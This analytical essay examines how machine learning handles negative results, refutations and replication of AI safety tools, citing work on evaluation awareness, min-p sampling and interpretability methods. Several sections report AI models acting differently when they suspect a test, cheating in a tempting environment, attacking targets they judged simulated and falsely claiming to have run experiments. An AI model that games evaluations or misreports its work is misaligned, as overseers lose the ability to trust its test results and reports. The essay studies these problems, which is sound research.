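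*Safetywashing* and *Measuring what Matters* both got in under the track's old name, but they don't show how many similar papers failed. Both also supplied something reusable, as the accepted critiques of SAEs did. Acceptance rates would be more informative, provided that someone allowed for one track being easier for everybody. Suppose the evaluations track accepted 30 per cent of sound negative results and 35 per cent of sound positive ones, and the main track accepted 15 and 25 per cent. Negative results would do 15 points better in the evaluations track, but positive results would do 10 points better there too. The advantage specific to negative results would be

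$$(30 - 35) - (15 - 25) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

Only NeurIPS could make this comparison properly, because it has the rejected papers and could ask independent raters to judge their soundness. Outsiders could already count how often reviewers of accepted negative results in each track ask for a fix, but they would miss the papers rejected for not having one.

### Models that suspect a test

Laboratories and government institutes publish many negative results about evaluations in blog posts, technical reports and system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests), which are not peer reviewed. Several of these results concern models' awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In December 2026 AISI reported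 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

How much this weakens a good score depends on several quantities. Let $s_T$ and $s_D$ be the shares of test cases and of real cases in which the model suspects a test, and let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be its rates of bad behaviour with and without that suspicion. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, the test understates the real rate of bad behaviour by

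$$(s_T - s_D)(b_0 - b_1).$$

AISI's 96 per cent is an estimate of $s_T$. This rate would not make the evaluation misleading if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, or if it behaved the same way whether or not it suspected one.

An outside test gives a rough idea of the other factor for Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of tests and, say, 10 per cent of real cases, it would cheat in about 8 per cent of tests and 31 per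 cent of real cases. This is only an illustration, since it combines figures from different tests, and peralice calls the result very tentative, as it came from a few days' work on a single environment.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective did. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

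The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and that hint may have mattered more than telling the model it was being tested. The findings also came from different models, and Fable 5.2 seems to have been the first that peralice saw react this way. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each model. They cannot assume that a model's suspicion of being tested makes its score too good, or correct the score by a standard amount.

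Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 falls short here, according to an outside critic writing as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The card reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, but offers little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. (AISI's 96 per cent is higher partly because it includes cases in which the model merely considered the possibility.)

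After the hacking incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the original exercise. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

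### Speed, outside review and interests

Publishing without peer review is much faster. AISI identified the hacking incident in July 2026 and published a report on 4 August. NeurIPS 2026 reviewers started on 29 May, and authors received decisions on 24 September. By the time a conference accepts a paper about a flawed evaluation, developers may have used that evaluation when releasing another model.

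Outside critics can do some of a reviewer's work after publication. cheema posted the critique of the system card on 12 November, within days of the model's release, and pointed out confusing wording and incomplete results. But Anthropic can ignore a forum post, whereas researchers have to answer their reviewers if they want a conference paper accepted.

The publishers also have their own interests. Anthropic sells the models it assesses. Its figure of 43 per cent is more credible for being unflattering, but readers still can't tell what the company chose not to measure. AISI doesn't sell models, but it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during the exercise, so it stood to gain from an account that stressed the model's failings, as Anthropic did from one that stressed the test's design. AISI did acknowledge the need for better security, and both organisations published their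 own investigations on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Readers who had seen only one investigation might not have known that the question was open.

Hsu and Arnesen's finding has had no such second opinion. A company that sells AI agents benefits from the conclusion that they behave better in real use than in tests. The evidence comes from production data, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see such data because users' conversations are private. Conference reviewers could have questioned whether the test cases were comparable to the real ones, but they too would have had to trust the data.

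## Refutation, replication and retraction after publication

Conference reviewers have a few weeks to find errors in a paper. Other researchers can take years, so they may catch a false claim about a safety tool that the reviewers missed.

Suppose a team publishes a lie detector that caught 45 of 50 lies. A second team attempts a replication by running the detector again, with or without the original code, to see whether it gets the same result, and it may well do so. Another researcher notices that the lies in the test set are all longer than the true statements, and shows that the detector is useless once the lengths match. This is a refutation, which shows that a particular claim is wrong. Neither a replication nor a refutation changes the original paper, which stays online.

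A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a paper by its authors or publisher. It shows that at least one of them no longer vouches for the paper, but not always which claims, if any, are false. A publisher might retract a paper about a safety tool because the authors had no right to use their data, even if the tool works.

A successful replication doesn't rule out a refutation. If a detector is actually measuring length, a second team using the same test set would probably get the same high score. A lower score in a replication may not prove much either, since a drop from 45 to 40 out of 50 could easily be chance.

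### Why conferences seldom retract papers

Journals have standing editors who can force a retraction or publish an erratum, while conferences are more temporary organisations. In the position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way to attach a correction to it. Authors decide whether to withdraw a paper, and doing so after acceptance is "culturally abnormal" even when they admit a mistake.

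Schaeffer and colleagues don't say how many papers have been withdrawn. They cite NeurIPS's 2025 guides for reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs to support the claim that nobody can force a withdrawal. Those guides are mainly about judging submissions, so they are only indirect evidence of what NeurIPS could do with a paper it has already published, and they don't cover ICML or ICLR.

For safety tools, the lack of a correction procedure probably does more harm than the lack of retractions. Most faulty papers are honest work that contains errors, and retracting them would also discard the sound parts. For example, a note on the proceedings page would have been enough to correct the mistake about Guided Backprop in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps".

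Errors can also spread to papers that nobody would think of retracting. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it rates highest. The formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this selection moves the output away from the model's usual behaviour, as

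$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Later work showed that this formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. For example, if a model gives each of two possible answers half of the time, and the reward model scores one higher, the best of 100 attempts will almost certainly be the higher-scoring answer. The true divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6. Researchers had used the formula to study what happens when a model is trained too hard to score well on a reward model, which is a safety question. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct value changes those studies' results.

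### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to each open a track for papers that challenge earlier research. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, and reviewers would check whether the original authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond. The proposal appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track, and a NeurIPS panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed it with two other position papers.

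Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences have given prizes to papers with serious faults. An ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that a way of condensing training data also protected privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that better reviewing would not solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and finding a deep flaw often takes longer than the review period.

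The examples show that bad papers get through peer review, but not how often. Some of the proposal's authors also have a personal stake, because they wrote refutations involved in three of the five main disputes it describes. They know those disputes well, but the researchers whose papers were criticised might describe them differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues rely largely on anecdotes for their claim that critics have nowhere to take their critiques. They acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication is scarce, and that each anecdote probably has another side. In one, a researcher found that a paper introducing a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and never documented it outside Twitter. In another, Schaeffer posted a public comment arguing that an ICLR 2025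 submission suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the submission but was overruled, and ICLR featured it as a Spotlight paper. A third researcher chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, but still had to push back hard against reviewers who reportedly did not care about the paper being criticised. None of the three anecdotes involves a reviewer insisting on a fix.

One objection to a new track is that critics can already use the main one. Agarwal and colleagues did so in 2021, when they re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. NeurIPS gave the critique an award. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that some of the criticised papers were six years old by then, and that the field had spent those years building on them. The delay is a fair concern,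 but a new track would have shortened it only if somebody had been ready to write the critique sooner.

Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would guard against this by requiring critiques to be rigorous, substantive, significant and constructive. The last requirement could bring back the demand for an alternative. They define a constructive critique as one that aims to improve the scientific record and "positively guide future research", in a professional tone. It could "potentially" offer corrections, other interpretations or suggestions for better practice. On a fair reading, none of these is compulsory, and a new method is not on the list. But a reviewer who believes that a critique without a fix cannot guide future research could cite this criterion to reject it. A refutations track would need an explicit exemption like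 the one NeurIPS gives its Negative Results papers.

The criterion of significance has a drawback for safety tools too. Reviewers would probably judge the influence of the criticised work by its citations, but a rarely cited evaluation that one developer uses to decide whether to release a model could matter more than a highly cited method that nobody relies on.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 paper that proposed a defence against adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues wrote a refutation claiming that the defence was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose reducing this risk through strict reviewing, possibly over several rounds, and by inviting the original authors to take part. The original authors are likely to notice when a critic has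 used the wrong settings, but they also have an interest in the outcome, so it would be safer to let them respond to the critique than let them score it.

Even with strict reviewing, a track for refutations has no place for a critic who tests a paper and confirms its results. Suppose ten teams independently test a lie detector that works, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly finding that it fails. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one team will make this mistake. If only failures can be published, readers will see any false failure but none of the confirmations. This is publication bias in the opposite direction, and the remedy is to publish successful checks as well.

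### The critique of min-p sampling

In June 2025, three of the proposal's authors released a refutation as a sample submission to their track. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) examined a paper on min-p sampling that was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR that year. ICLR had selected it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. Min-p sampling is not a safety tool, but the dispute is unusually well documented from start to finish.

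A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler decides which tokens are eligible. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps every token $i$ for which

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_j p_j.$$

With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, the cut-off is 6 per cent when the most likely token has a probability of 60 per cent, and 0.5 per cent when that probability is 5 per cent. The sampler can therefore choose from more tokens when no single token is very likely. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed the method, reported that it produced better and more diverse text than other samplers.

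Part of Nguyen and colleagues' evidence came from people who rated stories. The critics found that the paper omitted the ratings for basic sampling, which uses no cut-off, although these made up a third of the data. The authors added these ratings to the final version but did not update its conclusions. They had also claimed that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p in all settings, based on a single test that pooled them. The pooled data included a badly chosen version of top-p, which the authors later said to disregard.

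The critics ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with the two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5 per cent level, but in only one after a correction for running twelve tests. This is good evidence against the claim of consistent superiority, but it doesn't prove that min-p has no advantage. The critics go too far when they write in their abstract that the reanalysis "demonstrates" that min-p did not outperform the others. In their own results, min-p had the higher average score in all twelve comparisons. This is much weaker evidence than twelve independent successes, because the comparisons use the same raters and reuse the same min-p scores. Still, a small real advantage would fit the data quite well.

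The critics' work on benchmarks is more convincing. They noticed that in one of the original experiments, min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. More tuning can raise a method's best score by luck alone. If every setting is equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 settings will score about 1.5 points higher on average than a single setting. The critics therefore gave each sampler the same number of tuning attempts on a set of school mathematics problems, using nine models at 31 temperatures, and found that min-p largely matched the others.

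Nguyen and colleagues replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics, who had taken that format from the team's own public notebook, reran everything with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead on two models. The two sets of runs took about 6,000 hours on high-end chips, so refuting a paper can require a lot of computation.

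In another experiment, a language model judged the samplers' writing. Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two scores for min-p, 52.01, and the worse of two for top-p, 50.07. Using the better score for both samplers shrinks the gap from 1.94 points to 1.58. The selective reporting was a fault, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Finding the most striking error required no experiments. The submission claimed that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and that these had 1.1 million stars, roughly the site's equivalent of bookmarks. The critics added up the stars of the leading language-model repositories and got 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues had searched GitHub for "min-p", which brings up many unrelated projects. They removed both figures from the final version. The paper kept its oral presentation, even though three of the four reviewers and the area chair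 had praised the method's adoption before the figures were removed.

Their critique proposes no new sampler, but TMLR accepted it, and it then won an Outstanding Paper Award in the new Reproducibility Track at NeurIPS 2026. Its authors are due to present it there on 10 December, about 20 months after ICLR 2025. The case shows that a refutation can be published and even honoured without proposing an alternative. However, readers already had an alternative to use, as they did when SAEs performed worse than ordinary probes.

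### The Reproducibility Track and its interpretability papers

The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR 2018. In the early years, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the exercise. In 2026 the challenge became an official part of NeurIPS. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers concede that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't reward replications, because they bring no new architecture, record score or dataset. They promise to value failed reproductions as much as successful ones. Their announcement does not mention the proposal for a refutations track.

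TMLR must first accept every paper, and its criteria do not require novelty or impact. The MLRC committee then does a light review, mainly to check that the paper fits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the papers remain part of TMLR and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. The call also limits the track to studies of work published since 2025, so a new replication of the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps would be ineligible, even if many people still rely on them.

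MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers, about one for every 330 that the NeurIPS main track accepted the year before. (Another 88 journal papers reached the 2026 conference through a separate track.) At least four of the 16 concern interpretability, and two of those, by separate teams, examine the same paper on bilinear MLPs.

An MLP layer is one of the main building blocks of a language model. In an ordinary one, a nonlinear function acts on each internal number separately, which makes it hard to tell from the weights what the layer will do. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a variant that leaves this function out and multiplies two linear transformations of the input instead:

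$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Any output of such a layer can be written as a weighted sum of squares,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2,$$

where the directions $q_i$ and the strengths $\lambda_i$ come from the weights alone. For example, if the output is $x_1 x_2$, it equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. Someone reading the weights can see that the output rises when the two inputs agree in sign and falls when they differ, without running the model on any data.

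A method that works directly from the weights would appeal to a safety auditor, because it might find rare behaviours that an SAE may miss. Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) reported that in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling, a few interpretable directions accounted for much of what bilinear layers did. They concluded that these layers could replace the usual ones with competitive performance.

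Erlich, Ben Zion and Shashoua won an Outstanding Paper Award for their replication of this work, and Ahmadi, Bârsan, Jelínek and Sofroni wrote the other replication. MLRC lists titles and authors but not findings. The track accepts both confirmations and failures, so neither acceptance nor the award shows whether the original claims replicated.

A replication could easily confirm some of those claims and not others. Researchers can measure performance and whether a few directions are enough, but whether the directions are interpretable depends on who looks at them and what counts as an interpretation. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that the inventors of InstaHide called their method private without defining privacy, so nobody could ever show that they were wrong. Calling directions "interpretable" without defining the term can make that claim untestable too. Researchers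 replicating the work can make it testable by adding a random baseline, such as the directions from an untrained layer, and checking whether people who don't know the source can tell the difference.

Replication by two teams helps most if they work from different code, because teams that both run the original authors' program will reproduce its bugs as well as its results.

Two more of the 16 papers concern CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Kahleogullari and colleagues examined an SAE method from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025). Nuzhdin and colleagues re-examined a paper that used adversarial training to make CLIP easier to interpret.

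An earlier replication shows why a verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" can miss the most useful finding. Suppose a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is. A language model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or answer "Paris" from its training. In 2024 Ortu and colleagues identified attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that seemed to specialise in recalling the fact. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman et al., 2025) found that strengthening several of these heads together could improve factual accuracy by more than their separate effects would suggest. But it concluded that the heads regulate copying, reducing it when the prompt is false and increasing it when the prompt is true. An auditor who believed the original account might wrongly search those heads for the model's stored facts.

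Outsiders can inspect the methods behind some of the most important interpretability results but cannot rerun the experiments. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that several of its measurements come from companies' own reports on models that other researchers cannot access. Replication is therefore easiest for small open models and hardest for the commercial models whose safety matters most.

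The same review describes a correction to crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and are used to compare two models. A developer might use one to see what safety training added to a model. Early crosscoders found features that seemed to exist in only one of the two models, but later work traced this partly to how the crosscoders were trained. Some of the early findings are therefore in doubt, though nobody has estimated what share of those features was spurious. Crosscoders trained with a revised objective still picked out the difference in behaviour that the researchers expected.

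### Replication by coding agents

Sixteen papers a year are too few to check a field that publishes thousands. A blogger writing as probapproxincorrect, in *The illusion of peer review [Part 2/2]* proposes that authors be required to reproduce a paper under review at another conference before submitting their own. The replication would serve as a review and would be published even if the original was rejected. Readers of the post objected that this would be too much work on a tight schedule and that some teams would lack the computing power.

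Coding agents have since weakened the first objection. A summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. They fully reproduced 266 (12 per cent). An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 per cent.

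A small error rate in the judge could account for the figure of 23 per cent, because the agents had extracted about 16 claims per paper. If the judge went through all of them and wrongly faulted just 1.6 per cent of sound claims, about 23 per cent of sound papers would have at least one claim marked as false or contested. Teams also got conflicting results for 242 papers, which shows that a single attempt can be unreliable. Agents are probably most useful for deciding which papers a person should examine closely. The MLRC committee evidently sees promise in such methods, since it gave its Best Paper Award to a study by Iversen and colleagues that used agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

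### How far corrections travel

A correction only helps people who hear about it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a well-known 2019 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", with a critique published the same year in *Distill*, a respected online journal. The critique has 2 per cent as many citations as the original, so at least 98 per cent of the papers that cite the original do not cite the critique.

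This is a single pair, chosen to make a point, and the gap has other possible causes. The "too" in the critique's title, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", suggests that it adds to the original more than it overturns it. Authors who cite the original for some other finding have no reason to mention the critique. A fairer measure would count how many of the papers that repeat the disputed claim also mention the objection.

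Corrections by the original authors can be just as hard to find. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a way of representing documents as vectors, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that some of its results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. The correction to "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was evidently easy to miss too, since a 2024 review repeated the error.

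A conference could fix much of this by linking from the original paper's page to the critique, which it could do without deciding who is right. Schaeffer and colleagues ask for such links, but the call for the NeurIPS Reproducibility Track does not mention them. Someone who finds the min-p paper in ICLR's proceedings could therefore see that it was an oral presentation without learning that its refutation won an award.

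## What confidence the published record supports

A reader who misses the published refutation of a safety tool sees only the tool's successes, just as if the refutation had never been published. How far the reader should trust the tool depends on how many failures they are probably missing.

### Three passes and no failures

Suppose a reader thinks a lie detector has a 50 per cent chance of working. A working detector passes a test with probability 0.8 and a useless one with probability 0.3. The number of tests researchers run follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 5. Researchers publish every pass but each failure only with probability $q$. The reader finds three passes and no failures.

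If the detector works, researchers will on average publish $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ passes and $5 \times 0.2 \times q = q$ failures. If it is useless, they will publish 1.5 passes and $3.5q$ failures. The two counts are independent Poisson variables, and a Poisson variable with mean $m$ equals $k$ with probability $e^{-m}m^k/k!$. The likelihood ratio in favour of the detector is therefore

$$\frac{e^{-4}\,4^3/3! \times e^{-q}}{e^{-1.5}\,1.5^3/3! \times e^{-3.5q}} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^3 e^{-2.5(1-q)}.$$

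If researchers publish everything ($q = 1$), the ratio is 19 and the probability that the detector works is 0.95. If they publish a fifth of their failures, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the probability to 0.72. If they publish none, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability is 0.61. In that last case the reader learns nothing from the absence of failures, and the probability rises slightly from 0.50 only because three passes are more typical of a working detector than of a useless one.

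The reader also has to know roughly how many tests took place. With a mean of $\lambda$ tests, the exponent becomes $-0.5\lambda(1-q)$, which gives these probabilities that the detector works:

| Mean number of tests | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.2$ | $q = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| No idea | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Suppose a working detector passes 80% of tests and a useless one passes 30%, and researchers publish every pass but only a fraction $q$ of failures. If they ran about ten tests and published only the passes, three published passes are evidence against the detector, because a working one should have produced about eight. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can still compare the expected share of passes among published results, which is $0.8/(0.8+0.2q)$ for a working detector and $0.3/(0.3+0.7q)$ for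 a useless one. When $q = 0$, both shares are 1, so three published passes give this reader no evidence about whether the detector works.

Other assumptions matter as much as $q$. If weak baselines make the tests so easy that a useless detector passes 60 per cent of them, three passes raise the probability only to 0.70, even when researchers publish everything. The calculation also treats the tests as independent. Three passes on the same faulty test set provide little more evidence than one pass, which gives a probability of 0.73 at best.

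A published failure can be less damaging than it looks, because it shows that failures get published. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that researchers publish all their failures or none. The reader's confidence is then 0.67 after three passes and no failures, but 0.84 after three passes and one failure. If the two possibilities are less extreme, with researchers publishing either 10 or 90 per cent of their failures, the failure lowers the reader's confidence, but only from 0.73 to 0.65.

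### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

The reader in this example knows that failures are missing from the published record and corrects for them. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled a research community that does not make this correction.

In their model, researchers test a single claim again and again. A false claim passes a test with probability $\alpha$, and a true one fails with probability $\beta$. Researchers publish every positive result and a fraction $\rho_0$ of the negative ones. After each publication, the community updates its belief by Bayes' rule as if it had seen every result. If $p$ is the believed probability that the claim is true, then a positive or negative result moves the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a fixed step of

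$$d_1 = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad d_0 = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the lie detector ($\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$), the steps are +0.98 and −1.25. The community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it when belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 0.999, and rejects the claim when belief falls below a lower one, such as 0.001.

The fate of a false claim depends mainly on the average step. A published test of a false claim is positive with probability

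$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho_0},$$

so the average step is $d_1\omega_F + d_0(1-\omega_F)$. If researchers publish a fifth of their failures, 68 per cent of the published tests of a useless lie detector will be passes, and the average step is +0.27. Belief in the detector then tends to rise with every paper, and about 26 papers would take it from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

Setting the average step to zero gives the break-even rate,

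$$\rho_0 = \frac{\alpha\, d_1}{(1-\alpha)\,|d_0|}.$$

This rate is 9 per cent when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, 29 per cent when $\alpha$ rises to 0.25, and 34 per cent for the lie detector. The rate that prevents most errors is somewhat higher, because a false claim can still pass the threshold by chance. In their main examples, Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims were accepted as fact when researchers published negative results less than about 20 to 30 per cent as often as positive ones. They cite a real case below that range, antidepressant trials in which only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative.

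Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not reliably prevent false claims from being accepted. If new results move belief in the wrong direction on average, a higher threshold gives belief more time to drift that way. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and fewer than about 30 per cent of negative results published, stricter standards led to more false claims being accepted as fact. Publishing negative results does little harm to true claims. The community nearly always accepted them even when every negative result was published.

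Exaggerated results make the problem much worse. Suppose readers assume that a false claim passes 5 per cent of tests, but it passes 25 per cent because researchers try many analyses. With $\beta = 0.2$, the break-even rate rises from 9 to 59 per cent. A conference that welcomed negative results could still accept a useless tool if it overlooked uneven tuning, like that in the min-p paper.

A modeling study by Nissen and colleagues supports the NeurIPS rule that a negative result should be surprising. In some versions of the model, negative results became easier to publish as belief in the claim grew, because a failure is more interesting when everyone expects success. This greatly reduced the number of false claims accepted as fact in many of the scenarios. In that case, negative results about an obscure tool can go unpublished without much harm, provided that journals and conferences accept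 them once the tool is popular. SAEs fit this pattern, since the critical papers appeared when the method was most popular.

The model leaves out some ways science corrects itself. Researchers may lose interest in a doubtful claim without accepting or rejecting it. False facts also tend to conflict with other findings, and papers that resolve such conflicts are easy to publish. Safety tools may benefit less from this kind of correction, because if a tool wrongly classifies an AI model as honest, the error may not conflict with anything until the AI model does something dishonest in public.

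*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) applied the argument to machine learning and proposed a format much like registered reports, but did not estimate what share of negative results the field publishes. Without that figure, nobody can say whether machine learning as a whole is above or below the break-even rate. The record on SAEs is probably above it, given how many critiques have appeared, but a benchmark that only its inventors have tested could easily be below it.

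### What developers say about their tools

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that a false finding does little harm if everyone ignores it. The damage comes when the finding becomes accepted wisdom, which for a safety tool happens when a developer uses the tool to assess a model before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a recent example. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for motives that the model does not express. An NLA has two modified copies of a language model. One describes an internal activation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this objective does not itself require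 the description to be connected in meaning to the activation, and that other parts of the training keep the text in fluent English.

Anthropic had a Claude model use the NLA to investigate transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one, the monitored model wrote a computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that "in my runs" the second version won decisively, although it could not run code. At those words, the NLA described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic lists this under "Fabrication awareness", meaning that the model made something up and internally knew it.

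*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), posted in May, had already reported that NLA explanations contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training does not reduce the rate. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur at neighbouring tokens. In discussing its NLA results, Anthropic cites the paper that introduced the method but does not mention these false claims. It warns more generally that a sufficiently clever model might fool the whole assessment.

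The omission matters more for some conclusions than for others. The description of the game transcript is right that no experiment took place, which anyone can check in the transcript. It is harder to confirm that the model was aware of this, because the NLA's first half is a copy of the same model and might have inferred the fabrication from traces of the conversation in the activation. Anthropic's other main example has better support, because descriptions of an emotional support conversation as a graded exercise appeared at several points, and the model later considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play.

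Most of the readouts made the model look worse, so a false one would be more likely to cause needless alarm than false comfort. Anthropic's more reassuring conclusion, that none of the behaviours indicated significant misalignment, depends partly on whether an NLA would have revealed a worse motive if there had been one.

Later papers clarified the tool's strengths and weaknesses. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations in each of 40 conversations, and picked the true one all 320 times. When the alternative was a fluent version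 of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the monitor picked the true account only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. So an explanation can contain plenty of information about the right activation even when a reader cannot tell which of its sentences are true.

Researchers are also trying to repair the method. Chen proposed a new training objective that limits the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built several tests, including one for catching a silent fabrication, which Anthropic had used the tool to do. Performance improved on all the tests early in training but later declined on some. Their extensions to the method reduced the number of false claims. Within about six months, the published record on NLAs grew from a known fault to include several detailed tests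 and two attempted repairs, but most of this work came too late for the September assessment.

Anthropic has been more open about faults in its evaluations. In the same system card, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated (too easy to show differences between strong models). This criticism of the test is fair, but it also set aside a worrying score. Anthropic measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Doing so is much closer to lying than repeating the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA is, and the new model did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models.

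In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the model saturated many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on subjective judgement. It also discovered late in the process that it risked underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how reliably people could monitor the model's reasoning. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card that its interpretability analyses indicated the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless or destructive.

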